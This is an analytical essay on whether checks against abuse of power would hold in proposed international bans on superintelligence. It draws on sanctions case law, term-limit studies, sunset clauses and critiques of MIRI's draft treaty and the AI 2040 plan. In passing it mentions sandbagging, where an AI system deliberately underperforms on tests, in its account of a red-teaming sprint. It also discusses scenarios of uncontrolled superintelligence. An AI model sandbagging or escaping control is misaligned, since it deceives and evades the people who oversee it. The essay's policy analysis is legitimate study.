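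The European Union had carried out the freeze through its own regulation, which Kadi could challenge in EU courts. In September 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or let him respond to it. The judges did not claim any power over the Security Council, and they left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its mistake. Officials sent Kadi a short summary of the allegations and kept him on the list. He sued again, won again in 2010, and won the final appeal in July 2013. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

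After the judgment, European states could not obey both the court and the council. In December 2009, the council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, which many lawyers attribute to this pressure. Under a 2011 change, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the full council. Before that, one objection was enough to keep a person on the list.

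By 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases through this procedure and granted 71 of the requests, or about 70 percent (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). These figures make it hard to argue that the office was only for show, but they don't measure how many listings were mistakes. The ombudsperson considers whether there are good grounds for a listing today, so some of the 71 successful applicants may once have had links to al-Qaeda and dropped them. The figures also leave out people with a good case who never applied.

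The ombudsperson's office is also fragile. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) reported that the post of ombudsperson was still vacant on 7 February 2018. Staff kept the office running informally. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have no ombudsperson.

An engineer on a visa-ban list under MIRI's draft would be in roughly Kadi's position in 2001, able only to ask a government for help. Like the UN, the CTB would rely on national laws and officials to apply its decisions, so a national court could annul the local measure, as the European court did. This worked for Kadi because the judges were independent and the EU was too large for the Security Council to ignore. A ruling from a court in a small country might only lead to a complaint against that country under Article XI. *A Narrow Path* proposes a tribunal from its second phase on, which could provide a more direct way to challenge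 a listing if it heard cases from individuals.

The comparison fails where speed matters. Kadi waited almost seven years for the first favourable judgment and eleven to get off the UN's list. A laboratory whose chips stood idle that long would go bankrupt. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If a court unfroze a bank account by mistake, officials could freeze it again and would have lost some money, but if a court mistakenly allowed a dangerous training run, the harm might be irreversible. The ombudsperson's rule would therefore suit restrictions on people, such as visa bans, employment monitoring and asset freezes, which could end after 60 days unless the whole council wanted to keep them. A laboratory that wanted to restart a large training run would still need permission first, and an appeal could safely offer it no more than a quick decision, with reasons, and compensation if the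 inspectors were wrong.

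## Statistical studies of whether written limits hold

Most studies that count how often written limits on power hold cover national governments, which have a much longer record of such limits than treaty bodies do. The results are mixed. Since 2000, about two thirds of attempts to get around a presidential term limit have succeeded, but most presidents left on time and never tried.

### Why comparisons mislead

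Suppose a researcher finds that countries with a written ban on torture mistreat fewer prisoners than countries without one. The ban may have restrained the police, or perhaps only governments that already opposed torture adopted a ban, and they would have behaved just as well without it. Statisticians call the second possibility selection, and it affects every study in this field.

Selection can also make a limit look weaker than it is. A country that has just removed a dictator has good reason to adopt presidential term limits, but it may still have weak courts and a powerful army. Its presidents might therefore overstay more often than presidents in countries without term limits, even if the limit restrains some of them.

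The same problem would arise with a ban on superintelligence. The governments most willing to let an outside auditor examine the enforcing body would probably be those least interested in misusing that body, so twenty years without a scandal would be weak evidence that the auditor had prevented abuse.

### Rights with and without organisations

The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tried to deal with selection in their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). Versteeg had gone through every national constitution in force in 1946, along with all later amendments and replacements, and recorded when each right appeared or disappeared. The database now covers 194 countries up to 2016. *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights* explains how Chilton and Versteeg used it to test eight rights.

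They call three of the eight rights organisational: freedom of religion, the right to unionise and the right to form political parties. People exercise these through churches, unions and parties, which have members, money and a motive to defend the rights. The other five are individual rights: free speech, freedom from torture, freedom of movement, education and health care.

Chilton and Versteeg tested each right with four comparisons, each more demanding than the last. For the right to unionise, they used a score of how freely workers could organise and bargain in practice. Countries with the right scored slightly better than countries without it, and countries that adopted it scored better in the five years after adoption than in the five years before. Over the same periods, workers' freedoms gradually declined in countries that had not changed their constitutions on this point, so the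 adopters weren't just following a worldwide trend. The link also remained in a regression, which tries to separate the effects of several factors. But little changed after countries adopted the individual rights.

None of the four comparisons rules out a change of government as the cause. Workers' freedoms improved in the year of adoption, which is sooner than lawsuits usually take effect. A new government that was friendly to unions might have both amended the constitution and told the police to leave strikers alone. Chilton and Versteeg acknowledge that their regressions can't establish causation, so they also use case studies.

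The two had found the same contrast among six political rights four years earlier, in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016). *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?*, by Bjørnskov and Mchangama, looked at individual rights in 160 countries from 1960 to 2010. It similarly found no clear evidence that constitutional rights to education, health or social security did much good. This supports the theory's claim that writing individual rights into a constitution does little, but it doesn't test whether organisations make the difference.

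Linos (2021), in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, reviewed the book and explained why organisational rights might hold up better. A union or a church gives its members benefits that outsiders don't get, so people keep paying their dues even when no right is under threat. Groups that campaign against torture have no such natural membership. A union or church is also a legal entity separate from its members. It can sue, rent an office and hold a bank account, and it can keep its members' names from the government. Long-established organisations also tend to do better than new ones. In Poland, protest groups that formed in response to a government crackdown could not stop it. Linos also notes that the governments that violate rights most are often the least open about it, so the data are probably worst for the countries that matter most.

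By this standard, the whistleblower rules in MIRI's draft are an individual right. They are unusually detailed, but an engineer who reports an abuse would face a government alone. An international association of AI researchers could pay for a lawyer, pass on a complaint without naming its source, and keep asking about a member who had disappeared. It would need to offer ordinary benefits, such as legal insurance or help finding jobs, so that people joined before they had anything to report. It should also exist before the ban starts. A treaty could then give it standing to complain, which MIRI's draft gives only to governments.

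Chilton and Versteeg think organisations can defend their rights even without democracy or independent courts. That is encouraging for a treaty with China as one of its two leading members. But China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so a researchers' association there would first need the right to exist.

AI companies are far better organised than researchers. If safeguards work mainly for those with an organisation behind them, the companies would use them most, and many companies would like the ban to fail. A right of appeal that only a company could afford might weaken the ban without protecting researchers.

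### Presidents who were due to leave

A term limit is a simple test of whether written rules restrain powerful people, because anyone can count the years. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) tried to cover every country that had presidential term limits at any time since 2000, except some very small or unusual ones. They found 234 cases, in 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term had run out by August 2018. For each country, they used news reports and earlier research to write a memo on whether anyone had tried to evade the limit and what happened.

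They counted 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. According to the essay's introduction, about one third of presidents tried, but 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. The limit held on 194 of the 234 occasions, or 83 percent.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Getting a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
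| Installing a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

No president in the survey ignored the constitution outright. China's government routinely violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending that promise. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of a third term, the legislature amended the constitution first, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because everyone can see when a numerical limit is broken, whereas it is easy to dispute whether a government has breached a broad principle.

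A FLOP threshold is a more obvious limit than a rule that a developer's safety case must be convincing. Under MIRI's draft, however, the United States and China could amend the limit in a day, so its obviousness might only force them to do so openly. Most constitutions, by contrast, require a large legislative majority, a referendum or both, and 15 of the 40 attempts at amendment failed. These requirements offer little protection if one party controls every stage. Rwanda required three quarters of both chambers and a referendum, and President Paul Kagame's supporters won all three votes easily.

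Less direct routes succeeded more often, with new constitutions, court rulings and delayed elections working in 13 of 14 attempts. The numbers are small, and a president who controls the highest court could probably succeed by other means too. Still, the results give drafters some reason to worry about more than the amendment clause. In MIRI's draft, the CTB can "elaborate" what counts as dangerous AI development, which is much like reinterpreting a limit in court. Governments could also replace an expiring ban with a new treaty and restart the time limit. A sunset clause could count the years under any earlier agreement, though the same governments could drop that rule too.

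### Who stopped them

According to Versteeg and colleagues, Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to stop a president from evading term limits, when it refused to let Álvaro Uribe run for a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop its president but failed. In about 30 percent of the successful evasions, courts helped the president, often because the president's allies sat on them. Only one attempt to use a court to evade term limits failed, because a regional court intervened. Presidents usually have less control over judges from several countries.

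Most of the failed attempts met widespread public resistance, particularly when parties, unions, students, clergy and businesses joined forces. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the parliament building. It is harder to prove that resistance caused the failures, because the researchers already knew how each attempt had ended, and weak presidents may both attract protests and lose votes in parliament.

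The survey also leaves out presidents who never tried to stay past their limits because they expected to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay on, but he took no steps because it would never have worked. His case doesn't count as an attempt, although it may be the clearest example of a term limit working. The two-thirds success rate therefore applies only to presidents who thought they had a chance.

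More recent counts suggest that evasion remains common, though none repeats the 2020 survey with both successes and failures:

- Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy group Freedom House, found at least 36 countries where the current leader had changed the rules or benefited from a change. More than 85 percent of presidents seeking to extend their time in office governed countries that Freedom House rates as not free.
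- In Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), the count is 14 African countries whose leaders had stayed beyond two terms. Compliance had been improving from 2000 to 2015 and then got worse.
- GIGA, a German research institute, counts about 60 approved changes to term limits in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa since the late 1990s.

Abolishing term limits seems to help presidents stay in office longer. In *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021) compared leaders' time in office between 1875 and 2015 and found that presidents with authoritarian ambitions who abolished their term limits stayed more than 40 percent longer. Part of that gap probably exists because a president who can abolish a term limit is likely to be in a strong position already.

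A treaty agency has no citizens of its own, and the public is unlikely to protest if the CTB lowers a computing threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP. The nearest equivalents to those coalitions are the governments without a seat on the council, together with universities, researchers and companies. The assembly in MIRI's September draft would have given those governments somewhere to organise. The results for presidents apply more directly to the national regulators in *A Narrow Path*, which would have citizens, opposition parties and courts around them. These checks would protect people best in countries that were already fairly free.

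### Term limits for an agency head

MIRI's draft limits the Director-General to eight years, but the council can end the appointment sooner. Grothe and Vaughan note that parliamentary countries generally have no term limits for prime ministers, who can stay in office only while they keep lawmakers' confidence. Similarly, the United States and China wouldn't need a term limit to remove a Director-General if both wanted to.

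The eight-year term limit matters when the United States and China disagree about the Director-General. A Director-General who does favours for the United States could survive China's objections for years, because a recall presumably takes both votes. The limit ends the job after eight years even if the United States objects. But the two governments then have to agree on a successor, and leaving the old Director-General in charge until they do has the same effect as delaying an election. The treaty could name a deputy who takes over automatically and is not eligible for the permanent post.

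A term limit also restrains only the person who holds the office. Most of the power is in the council, where the United States and China would keep their seats indefinitely.

Dixon and Landau's *Constitutional End Games* (2020) argues that ambitious presidents are more likely to accept a limit that makes them leave office for one term than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. Similarly, an agency's officials might resist a limit on their powers less if it were temporary. For example, their power to interview researchers could lapse for two years, after which they could ask for it again with fresh evidence.

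### What an expiry date does

American states have tested sunset clauses on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within a few years. The campaign group Common Cause promoted the idea. Legislatures usually review an agency's work before they decide whether to renew it. Counting closures would not show how well sunset laws work, because states also close agencies without using these laws, and closing a minor board that did little has little effect.

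Licensing boards show how easily an agency can survive its expiry date. A board that licenses barbers keeps out some of their competitors, so when the board is due to expire, barbers come to the hearing to defend it. Customers might save a little on each haircut if the board closed, but hardly any will travel to the state capital to argue for that, so nearly everyone at the hearing wants the board to continue.

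If a superintelligence ban had an expiry date, AI companies, and any government that expected to win a race, would gain enormously from letting the limits on training lapse. Few people would gain from ending interviews with researchers or the tracking of their jobs, and those few might be afraid to object. An expiry date would therefore be most likely to end the limits on training, where a lapse is most dangerous, and might do nothing about surveillance unless researchers had an organisation to speak for them. Drafters could partly correct for this by requiring the agency to publish how often it had used each power.

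An expiry date can also give one politician leverage over unrelated matters. In 2017, the Texas lieutenant governor held back a bill needed to keep several agencies open, including the state's medical board, to force a special session on unrelated laws. A government on MIRI's council could similarly hold up the renewal of inspections to win unrelated demands.

Treaties often have expiry dates. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos coded a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have a fixed duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Seventy percent let members withdraw, and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend an obligation for a time without leaving. The exemptions in MIRI's draft work a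 little like an escape clause, except that either council member can veto them.

These figures cover what states write down, not whether expiry dates restrained anyone or how many agreements were simply renewed. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested why states choose expiry dates. States were more likely to set a fixed duration when they were unsure how an agreement would turn out and disliked risk, and less likely when doing so had serious drawbacks. The uncertainty about superintelligence is extreme, which would favour a fixed term. But the possible harm if the ban lapsed at the wrong moment is also extreme, and MIRI's choice of unlimited duration gives priority to avoiding that harm.

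A fixed term might also make a treaty easier to conclude. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also used a random sample, found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements. States bargain harder over terms that may bind them forever. Some of the difference may be due to selection, because governments probably save permanent treaties for their most difficult problems. Even so, a government in a hurry to stop a dangerous race might accept a renewable treaty sooner than a permanent one.

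### How international organisations end

An agency could outlive its purpose even if every rule worked as intended. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined about 560 organisations formed by governments since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist, although researchers had long assumed that such organisations almost never do. The study used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long something lasts and which characteristics affect that, and found that organisations with many and varied members tended to last longer.

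The third of organisations that have closed did so over a very long period, so the risk in any one year is low. An organisation with a constant 1 percent risk of closing each year has about a 40 percent chance of being gone after 50 years. Small organisations also close more often than large ones. An agency that polices the world's computing power would be a major organisation, and according to *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), only 21 of those have ended since 1815.

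Organisations often end for reasons unrelated to whether they are still needed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?* (2020), identifies outside shocks, such as war, as a leading cause. A war between the United States and China could destroy the CTB while superintelligence was still dangerous. Many other organisations survive in name only. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. Most of the others had stopped making progress towards their goals without closing. A trade body in that condition wastes some money, but an AI agency might still hold files on thousands of researchers and have the legal right to enter data centres. Its treaty should require it to destroy those files and return its powers if it stops doing its work.

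Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that states often create a new organisation when they could reform the old one. The two governments could avoid the CTB's confidentiality rules in this way, by leaving the rules unchanged and moving sensitive inspections to a new joint body that had no such rules. A clause applying the same protections to any body that carries out inspections under the ban would make this harder.

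An international organisation usually suffers little harm when one member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers exits from 1815 to 2014 and finds that organisations are more likely to die when several members leave, while the exit of a region's dominant power can lead to reforms that strengthen the organisation. But hardly any of those organisations depended on two members as completely as the CTB would. If either the United States or China left, the agency would lose one of its two funders and half of its governing council. The remaining power would then make every decision alone until the treaty changed, and it would control any amendment.

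## What critics and hostile reviewers found, and how the authors reply

On 13 June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, began a red-teaming sprint on ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*. Outside participants attacked the plan as an opponent would, wrote up its weaknesses and suggested fixes. At least one submitted an entry the next day.

That entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined six of the plan's policies. According to the summary preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, it criticises vague definitions, technically unsound rules about what AI systems may be capable of, an unfair licensing system, a lack of planning for rare disasters, and weak incentives for states to sign. The entry proposes oversight that starts in chip factories, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up.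 The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted its points about the weak incentives to join the Phase 0 treaty and about sandbagging, which is when an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, the essay on China from the same sprint, describes four ways the plan could fail there. Regulators might give in to officials or companies, and local governments might protect a profitable laboratory. A laboratory might train several models below the FLOP limit and merge them. Finally, the national government might lose interest in the treaty once China could make its own advanced chips. The essay's best evidence comes from the clean-air campaign of 2013–2017. Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

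Nearly all of these findings concern a ban that is too weak. The complaint about unfair licences comes closest to abuse of power. In the essay, the captured regulator lets a laboratory build something dangerous. The same regulator could just as easily close a company that had annoyed the Communist Party, but the essay doesn't pursue that case.

The suggested fixes would mostly give the enforcers more power. The essay considers stronger central supervision and a role for the Party committees already inside Chinese technology firms, though it warns that more central control has its own risks. A mayor would have less influence over an inspector from Beijing, but nobody in the province could stop that inspector from abusing the job.

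The sprint's question may explain this emphasis. People asked how a plan to prevent superintelligence could fail naturally think of somebody building superintelligence. A sprint on how a hostile government might use the plan's regulators would probably have produced quite different entries.

ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* recommends conditional agreements, so that no country stops while others continue. This could also give small states a little leverage, because their promises would lapse if a great power cheated, though they would first have to detect the cheating.

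### The tools a ban leaves behind

A month after the sprint, *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) criticised MIRI's work from the opposite direction. It called *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, the MIRI paper that preceded the draft agreement, an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objected to compulsory surveillance and off switches in hardware, chip tracking, centralised data centres and enforced limits on algorithms. It argued that such a system would give governments unprecedented powers, invite corruption, and undermine the freedom it was supposed to protect.

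The objection applies even if the government that joins has good intentions. Suppose a country joins MIRI's agreement under a government that wants only to prevent extinction, and ten years later a different government takes office. The new government inherits a register of every large group of AI chips on its territory, and perhaps a way to switch them off. It may also inherit officials who are used to questioning AI researchers, and files on where those researchers work. Creating all this for political purposes would have been slow, expensive and conspicuous, but now the government only has to instruct the people who already run it. It could refuse passports to researchers who criticise it, or cut off computing to a university where the opposition is strong.

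Force raises the same problem abroad, since a later government could cite Article XII to justify destroying a rival's data centre.

The risk of abuse grows with the length of the ban. If the chance that a government turns the system to other ends is 2 percent a year (an invented figure), the total risk is about 10 percent over five years and 45 percent over thirty. MIRI thinks the halt may have to last decades. A safeguard that depends on the good character of the first officials would therefore have to survive many changes of staff and several changes of government.

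### MIRI's comparison of two dangers

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse a ban's monitoring powers, but reply that the present course is more dangerous. A private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold that control, and they might gain so much economic and military power that nobody could ever remove them. A ban would give societies time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

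This argument has considerable merit. A government that abuses a chip register can still lose an election, a war or the loyalty of its police, but one that controls a superintelligence may not need cooperation from any of its citizens. Many people who disagree with MIRI about the remedy also fear that a tiny group could gain permanent control.

MIRI's argument about the one to ten people is strongest, though, for readers who don't share its pessimism about control. A company can rule the world through a superintelligence only if it can control the system, and MIRI thinks developers are not on track to solve that problem. Suppose developers have a 20 percent chance of keeping control, and half of those cases end in permanent tyranny. A race then has a 10 percent chance of ending in tyranny and an 80 percent chance of ending with AI that nobody controls. If the ban's powers had a 15 percent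 chance of producing a tyranny, the ban would be more likely than the race to lead to one. It would still be a much better choice, because it avoids the 80 percent chance of uncontrolled AI. If the chance of control is instead 90 percent, the race leads to tyranny 45 percent of the time, well above the ban's 15 percent.

Even if the race is worse in every respect, that is a reason to have a ban, but not to choose this one. A ban with an outside auditor and a court would also keep superintelligence away from those ten people, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agreement needs such protections.

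MIRI has less to offer on that question. Scher and colleagues expect multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency to reduce the risk that governments misuse their new powers, but they don't give an example of these safeguards working. They cite as precedents the US government's extensive surveillance, controls on sensitive exports, inspections of nuclear facilities and restrictions on what scientists may publish about nuclear research. These precedents show that a democracy can hold such powers without becoming a dictatorship, but they don't show that it will respect the limits on those powers.

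American surveillance is a discouraging precedent. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a law that covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court approved the programme, and some members of Congress knew about it. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised collection on that scale, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The law's narrow wording and the division of control had failed to stop it for seven years. Publicity helped end it, but that publicity came from a leak, and the United States had courts and a free press to act on it.

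Narrow authority is also hard to promise before anyone has drawn the boundaries. In an online discussion of the draft, a reader summarised its article on research as a committee that decides which research to ban. One of the drafters answered that the team did not yet have good answers about the details. Another reader thought the limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites was too strict, because the largest training runs, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years, and no model of that size had yet caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years for such a run after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. A MIRI researcher replied that the draft's ceiling for training is 10²⁴ FLOP, five hundred times lower. At the rate of progress MIRI assumes, a tenfold improvement would take only about two years. The reach of the monitoring thus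 depends on how dangerous the enforcers believe small models are, and a cautious enforcer will always have a reason to extend it.

When MIRI announced the draft agreement, it planned a follow-up post on authoritarianism. Four posts from November 2025 on the MIRI Technical Governance Team blog explain or defend the draft, covering the FLOP thresholds, secret projects, the resemblance to a military alliance, and countries that refuse to join. None of the blog's post titles up to September 2026 mentions authoritarianism.

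### Slowing down instead of stopping

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040*, which presents what they call the least bad plan they know of. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes an AI race that ends in extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. The new plan, called Plan A, is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived.

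AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies on openness, whereas MIRI's draft relies on prohibition. Under its plan, all AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. The two powers also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either can disable the other's AI chips but would expect to lose its own in return.

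| | MIRI's draft | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned until the council decides otherwise | Delayed to 2040, while AI gradually becomes more capable |
| Research on more capable AI | Restricted, and partly banned | Public |
| Leading developers | Nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exemption | By 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries |
| New models that anyone can download | Allowed below the training limits | None from large companies after 2030 |
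| Main threat against a violator | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Loss of computing power |

If research is public, nobody has to interview scientists to find out whether they are working on forbidden ideas, which is one tool that worries MIRI's critics. A government would also find it harder to use AI against its citizens if those citizens could see how companies train it and choose a provider in another country.

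But the slowdown creates a problem that MIRI's ban is meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model because governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it. They expect controls on use to be more invasive. Under *AI 2040*, increasingly powerful models would be in use throughout the 2030s, and somebody would have to make sure that customers didn't use them to design a weapon or a better AI.

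The story format also limits what *AI 2040* can show about abuse. Its authors recommend "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a policy would succeed and looking for where the story stops being plausible. This method is good at exposing vague plans, but in this scenario the United States makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. The scenario can therefore show how China might cheat, but not whether the deal would restrain an American president who wanted to misuse it.

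Critics have also pointed out that the deal has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode, a training practice becomes unacceptable because most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. One critic argued that two governments were unlikely to expose their economies to each other without first agreeing on how to settle disputes. Either might use the off switch for reasons unrelated to AI, especially if it depended less on AI chips than its rival did. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak here because radar can detect a missile launch, while the warning that somebody is close to superintelligence may come from experts who disagree. One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought the loose version much safer than no deal.

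*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* doubts that the two sides would get that far. Sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up would attract Beijing, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections cannot fix this, because each government would object to the terms even if it could verify them.

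### Drug factories and chip factories

Critics also called *AI 2040* authoritarian, although its authors had tried hard to spread power out. The fullest reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the plan's chip rules to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacists record sales in a database that doctors can consult. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not produced a police state. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them.

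Alexander estimates that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. By the plan's estimate, a secret project would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model. Alexander adds that people already accept a lot of surveillance. In January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, and hardly anyone protested. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user to the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada. *AI 2040* would give consumers more privacy than they have now by stopping companies from keeping records of their conversations.

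This is a good defence of inspecting factories and data centres, but not of everything in MIRI's draft. Alexander contrasts the Xanax rules with the ban on cocaine, which led to street searches and armed raids on homes. The Xanax rules are probably less intrusive because they apply mainly to businesses that want to keep their licences, while police have to enforce the cocaine ban against individuals who hide. MIRI's rules for large data centres resemble the Xanax rules, but its research ban and its search for people with more than 16 chips are closer to the cocaine ban.

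Zvi Mowshowitz argues more briefly in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that dealing with large problems often requires real sacrifices, and that people should not equate accepting them with authoritarianism. This is a fair point about language, since calling every inspection totalitarian makes it harder to notice the ones that are. But the argument doesn't help us judge whether a particular power has an adequate check on it.

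Alexander concedes the most important point, that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. It might ban downloadable models, for instance, without making companies publish their research. Other critics generalized this, arguing that for any plan that protects citizens' privacy, there is a nearly identical plan without the protection that would benefit the governments in charge more. One of *AI 2040*'s authors answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are less dangerous than one dictator.

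The argument applies equally to MIRI's draft and to *A Narrow Path*. The argument would be less damaging if governments could not keep the powers after dropping the protections. A treaty could, for example, end foreign inspectors' access to a country's data centres whenever the rule against storing users' conversations lapses. A government that wanted the inspections would then have a selfish reason to preserve the privacy rule.

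### How a ban would end

MIRI would keep the ban until alignment research had a long record of success. Some advocates of a slowdown say this condition is unworkable, because the ban would hold back the research that must succeed before it can be lifted. Researchers learn a lot by experimenting on capable models, and they could use such models as assistants. Thirty years of work with weak AI might therefore achieve less than ten years of work with strong AI under tight control.

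Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be irresponsible, because early human-level AI might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and a system capable enough to solve it might already be too dangerous to trust. The two sides disagree about whether any AI is both capable enough to help and weak enough to control. MIRI's ban wastes years if there is a wide range of such systems, but if there are hardly any, a slowdown only briefly delays the disaster that a race would cause.

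Defenders of the ban also replied that the agreement does have an exit, since its governing body can change the rules once researchers present convincing evidence of safety. They saw no point in specifying more now, because later decision-makers will know far more. In the meantime, a team that needed more computing power for a safety experiment could apply for it, and independent researchers could judge the request. An advocate of the slowdown answered that a body that kept approving more such projects would end up running something very like *AI 2040*.

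That is probably true, and it makes the dispute look smaller. But both versions leave the exit to the judgement of whoever is in power at the time, which is a problem for anyone worried about abuse. In MIRI's draft, either council member can refuse an exemption for a safety experiment, and the articles do not provide for the panel of independent researchers that the draft's defenders imagine.

*Alignment to Evil* argues that the exit from a ban may be the most dangerous moment. The governments that set up the shutdown would also decide who builds superintelligence afterwards and for what purpose, and an authoritarian government could take over that project. By then the ban would have removed every competitor, and the project might have solved the alignment problem, so the system would do what its owners wanted. The essay also gives a reason to doubt this outcome. Alignment needs honest technical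 advice, and a ruler who dismisses people for bringing bad news is likely to build an uncontrollable system instead, though that system would kill everyone.

MIRI suggests that the project should be globally monitored, which partly meets this objection. But Japan or Brazil could monitor every stage of such a project and still have no say in what its owners did with the result. States would have the most influence over how the result is used before they signed, while the two leading powers still needed their cooperation.

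Some people who want a pause want it to be permanent. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) describes plans to "fortify" a global pause so that it could last indefinitely. A permanent ban would avoid the struggle over who builds superintelligence first, but it would also need permanent enforcers.

A ban may also collapse without anyone deciding to end it. One advocate of the slowdown reported that long bans often broke down in war games. After a collapse, the advantage would go to whichever government had kept the most chips and the best secret research. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the most likely to have both.
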